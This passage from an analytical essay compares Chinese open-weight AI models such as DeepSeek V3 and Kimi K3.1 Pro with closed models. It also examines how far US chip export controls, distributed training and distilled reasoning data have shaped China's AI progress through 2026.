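Outside comparisons mostly support the claim that V3 was about as good as GPT-4o, which was no longer at the frontier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, combined four benchmarks into a score on which V3 got 94.1 and GPT-4o 95.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives a less favourable result. It puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, a closed model released 9.8 months earlier, which is the widest gap in its records. The two results are closer than they look, because GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and a model that equalled it in December was still seven months behind.

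Neither comparison tests Clark's suspicion that Chinese labs inflate their scores. A better check is to compare results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. *How far behind are open models?* made this comparison in 2026 across 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Developers tuning their models to public tests could explain the difference, but the private tests may also measure harder skills. The figures cover open-weight models in general, so they can't show that Chinese companies tune to public tests more than others do, or that Tencent did so in 2024.

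In the same analysis, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, only weeks after V3 had shown the widest gap on the other measure. The two measures use different tests, which may explain some of the contrast. But R1 was built on V3, which suggests that much of V3's lag came from its limited training in reasoning and that the base model was not far behind.

### The gap in late 2026

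Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI found a slightly larger gap between open-weight and closed models, averaging four months since January 2026. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

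Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as V3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). When Moonshot announced it in October, it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, but by early December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on the same index.

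American companies now compare their models with Chinese ones, as Tencent once compared its own with Llama. Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026) reports that Amazon is promoting its new 1.1-trillion-parameter model as better value than Kimi K3, which Moonshot used as the base for K3.1 Pro. It adds that Amazon's earlier closed models had done only moderately well, and that competition among open-weight models pushed the company to release this one openly.

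## What did the Chinese models imply for US chip export controls?

The Chinese models showed that US controls hadn't stopped China from building good AI. But they were a poor test of stricter controls, because DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Chinese companies could legally buy until late 2023. Clark argued in December 2024 that computing power was the only thing Chinese developers lacked. He mainly cited DeepSeek's founder, but the founder had also described a gap in technique.

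### The chip rules up to December 2024

The US Commerce Department issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) explains that the rules restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips.

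The chip rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. *DeepSeek*, Gregory Allen's (2025) testimony to a congressional committee, explains how Nvidia used this loophole. US officials had assumed that designing a chip that exceeded only one limit would take years, and that until then Chinese customers would have to use a chip from 2017. But Nvidia builds spare capacity into its chips so that small defects don't ruin them, and it can disable parts of a finished chip by blowing fuses. It slowed the A100's links this way, left its processing power alone, and sold the result to China as the A800. The H800 was a similarly reduced H100.

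Former officials told Allen that the government had understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year came to more than $9 billion, though nobody outside the company knows how much of that came from A800s and H800s.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes the revised rule, which dropped interconnect speed as a test and covered any chip that exceeded either the old limit on processing power or a new limit on performance density (processing power relative to the chip's size). It also required a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is worse for training but good for running finished models.

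A third package followed on 2 December 2024, the day before *Import AI 393* came out. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it restricted 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The bureau also added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers.

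### Was compute the only gap?

Over three issues, Clark argued that Chinese labs had the data, talent, money and experience they needed, so only compute separated them from Western ones. He took Hunyuan-Large as evidence that Chinese companies could train very large models, and Qwen2.5-Coder as evidence that they had good data and algorithmic ideas. In no. 393, he quoted an interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

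But Liang also estimated that even the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result, because their model structures and training methods were worse. He estimated that they needed twice as much data too, which doubles the computation again, to four times as much. More chips could make up for both gaps, but the gaps are in efficiency, not chip supply. By his estimate, a Chinese lab with as many chips as OpenAI would have got only a quarter as much out of them. Clark quoted the estimate as a sign of how seriously DeepSeek took efficiency, without noticing that it undercut his conclusion.

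He also called it an open secret that many Chinese companies were "re-skinning" Meta's Llama models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had all the talent they needed. DeepSeek was an exception. Liang said that copying Llama's structure made sense for a company that wanted to launch applications quickly, but DeepSeek was aiming for AGI and had to do its own research. V3's efficiency suggests that this research succeeded.

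Clark's claim about money is also doubtful. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, noted that AI chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the US, which is odd if China is short of them. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also hadn't raised their spending on AI infrastructure as steadily as Google or Microsoft. Miller suggested that they might doubt the demand for their products, fear that a chatbot would say something sensitive about Xi Jinping, or still be cautious after the regulatory crackdown of 2019–2020. If so, part of the gap would have existed even without export controls.

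Liang could have been right even though rents were low, because a lab training a frontier model needs thousands of good chips in one place, and these can be scarce while older chips or small batches are cheap. He was in a good position to know what held DeepSeek back, although he had a reason to want the embargo lifted. Later evidence supports him on compute. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, a successor to V3, DeepSeek said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

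Even a real shortage shows only that the controls reduced the supply of chips. Whether they also held back Chinese models depends on what the same companies would have built with free access to chips, which nobody can observe.

### Did DeepSeek show that the controls had failed?

In late January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's low cost was roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat worse than the American models of a year earlier. He counted that as another factor of two, so V3 should have cost about an eighth as much to train as they did. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $30 million to $45 million, V3's $5.6 million was between a fifth and an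 eighth of it. That roughly fits his estimate, but both factors are his own guesses, and outsiders can't check what Claude cost.

Amodei expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. He thought AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the controls should be judged on whether they kept China from getting that many. A company could hide a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips, but hiding a hundred billion would be very hard. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND who spoke alongside Miller, also expected a delay, because the leading systems of the time used around 20,000 chips, a number a Chinese company could still get.

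Until the delay is over, supporters of this argument can explain away any good Chinese model. By December 2026 the gap between the best Chinese open-weight model and the best closed ones had narrowed to about three months. This doesn't settle whether the controls can widen the gap, because Chinese developers had kept getting American chips.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued nearly the opposite, that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. V3's design offers some support, since part of it was meant to work around the H800's slow links. But DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, is a trading firm, and Allen notes that such firms often run their own data centres and work hard to make them faster, so DeepSeek might have been unusually efficient even without the controls. It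 also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them too.

According to Allen, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek had at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, as well as 10,000 older A100s. Of these, only the H100 had never been legal to sell in China. If these figures are right, four-fifths of the 50,000 newer chips were types that China could buy legally at some point. DeepSeek's success would then have resulted mostly from where the US had set its limits, and less from smuggling.

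The figures came from anonymous sources, and Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls. But DeepSeek would have had a good reason to hide any H100s, since having them would breach US law. Large-scale smuggling did exist. Allen cites journalists who interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth over $100 million. Before inspections, some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines.

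Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to restrain China, but none in the claim that AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. He worried more about China making its own advanced chips. Two Chinese companies had legally bought American chipmaking tools by promising to make only less advanced chips, then sold the tools to SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker. Allen reported that SMIC expected to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. That would be enough to make millions of Huawei's AI chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, but SMIC has other customers and Huawei also needs phone chips.

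### How test-time compute changes the argument

Reasoning models increase the demand for chips after training. Heim gave the example of a model that takes ten seconds to answer instead of one. The chips can't serve anyone else during that time, so a company with a fixed number of them can serve only a tenth as many people. It then earns less and collects less data, which leaves it less able to pay for the next model. It can also run fewer AI agents to help with its own research. Heim thought the new limits on high-bandwidth memory would affect running models more than training them.

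Miller pointed out that this changes the purpose of the controls. A government can try to stop a rival from training a particular dangerous system, but limits on running models affect everything the rival's economy might use AI for.

In the short run, though, reasoning models made it easier to catch up. Amodei wrote that companies were still spending so little on the new kind of reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could afford that, which is how he explained R1. He expected the opportunity to disappear as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars.

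### Could distributed training get round the controls?

Clark thought that distributed training would make AI harder to control through compute. A government can fairly easily track who rents 5,000 chips, but would find it harder to track many groups with 100 each. Companies under export controls could also pool the chips they had.

INTELLECT-1 showed that the loss of efficiency could be small. Chip utilisation fell from the 43% baseline to 41.4% with machines across the US, 37.1% across the Atlantic and 36.2% worldwide. Even at the worldwide rate, the same work needs only about 19% more chip time. But training INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens took only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a six-hundredth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25% and the older, smaller Llama 2 7B got 45.3%.

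Training a larger model across several sites requires sending more data between them. At each step of ordinary training, every machine calculates how the parameters should change, and the machines then average their results. DeMo, a method from the start-up Nous Research and Durk Kingma, reduces this traffic. Each machine keeps its own momentum, a running average of recent changes, and shares only the parts that are changing fastest. Import AI reported that, for a model with 1 billion parameters, this cut the data sent at each step from 2,416.6 to 110.32 megabytes. Over a gigabit-per-second link, sending the data would take less than one second instead of 19.

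Clark quoted the researchers' claim of a reduction of "several orders of magnitude", but a factor of 22 is only slightly more than one order of magnitude. If traffic grows in proportion to size, a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would still need to send about 45 gigabytes at each step, which would take six minutes on the same link. Clark acknowledged that nobody knew whether the method would work at that size, but he was encouraged that Nous had used it to train a 15-billion-parameter model with results comparable to those of ordinary training.

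Clark guessed that someone would start a distributed run with 30 billion parameters by April 2025. Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion, that month. However, it started from a finished Alibaba model and distributed only the reinforcement learning, which is easier to distribute because most of the machines only have to generate answers. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI trained from scratch over the internet and released in 2026, seems closer to what he had in mind. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about a seventy-fifth of Llama's total.

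Distributed training seems to me a bigger problem for governments that want to monitor AI developers than for export controls. It lets people combine chips they already have, but it can't increase the number of chips in China.

### R1 and the 800,000 samples

By late January 2025, Clark was more worried about how easily reasoning ability could spread. DeepSeek had made R1 by fine-tuning V3 on a small number of long worked solutions and then applying reinforcement learning on problems with clear answers, such as maths and programming. It used that model to help produce about 800,000 samples, including questions, chains of thought and answers, and trained V3 on them.

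DeepSeek then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same samples, without any reinforcement learning. The best of them came close to OpenAI's o1-mini on Codeforces and beat it on MATH-500. Clark concluded that almost any good model could become a reasoning model this way, so governments that wanted to control AI would have to keep chains of thought from leaking as well as restrict chips and electricity. OpenAI had hidden its own models' chains of thought, but anyone could now download R1 and generate as many as they liked, which Clark called "a one-way ratchet forward".

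Clark's conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, which came from two families of models that were already good. The method also needs a stronger reasoning model to copy, so it helps followers more than it helps anyone trying to take the lead. And someone who copies R1's reasoning still needs chips to run the resulting model, and more of them than for an ordinary model of the same size. This is why Clark could write that some forms of control had become "moot" in the same week that his colleague Amodei called export controls more important than ever. Clark was writing about who could have a reasoning model, while Amodei was writing about who could build and run the most powerful ones.

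### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has changed course several times. It halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the US government received a 25% fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. In January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, officials began considering each export application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it.

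Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, a US official still described the number that had arrived as a "very small quantity", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but didn't explain why, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In his essay, Amodei put the price of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion. At that price, Nvidia's sales for the quarter would be about 120,000 chips, more than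 twice DeepSeek's reported stock in early 2025 but far fewer than the millions he wanted to keep out of China.

The export controls also left Chinese-owned companies free to rent time on advanced chips that someone else owned. They need a licence to buy such chips, even for use abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance to exporters. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict renting. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Exporters also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

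The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Even without smuggling, such rentals make it harder to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese models, since a Chinese company could have trained its model on American chips in Malaysia without buying any.
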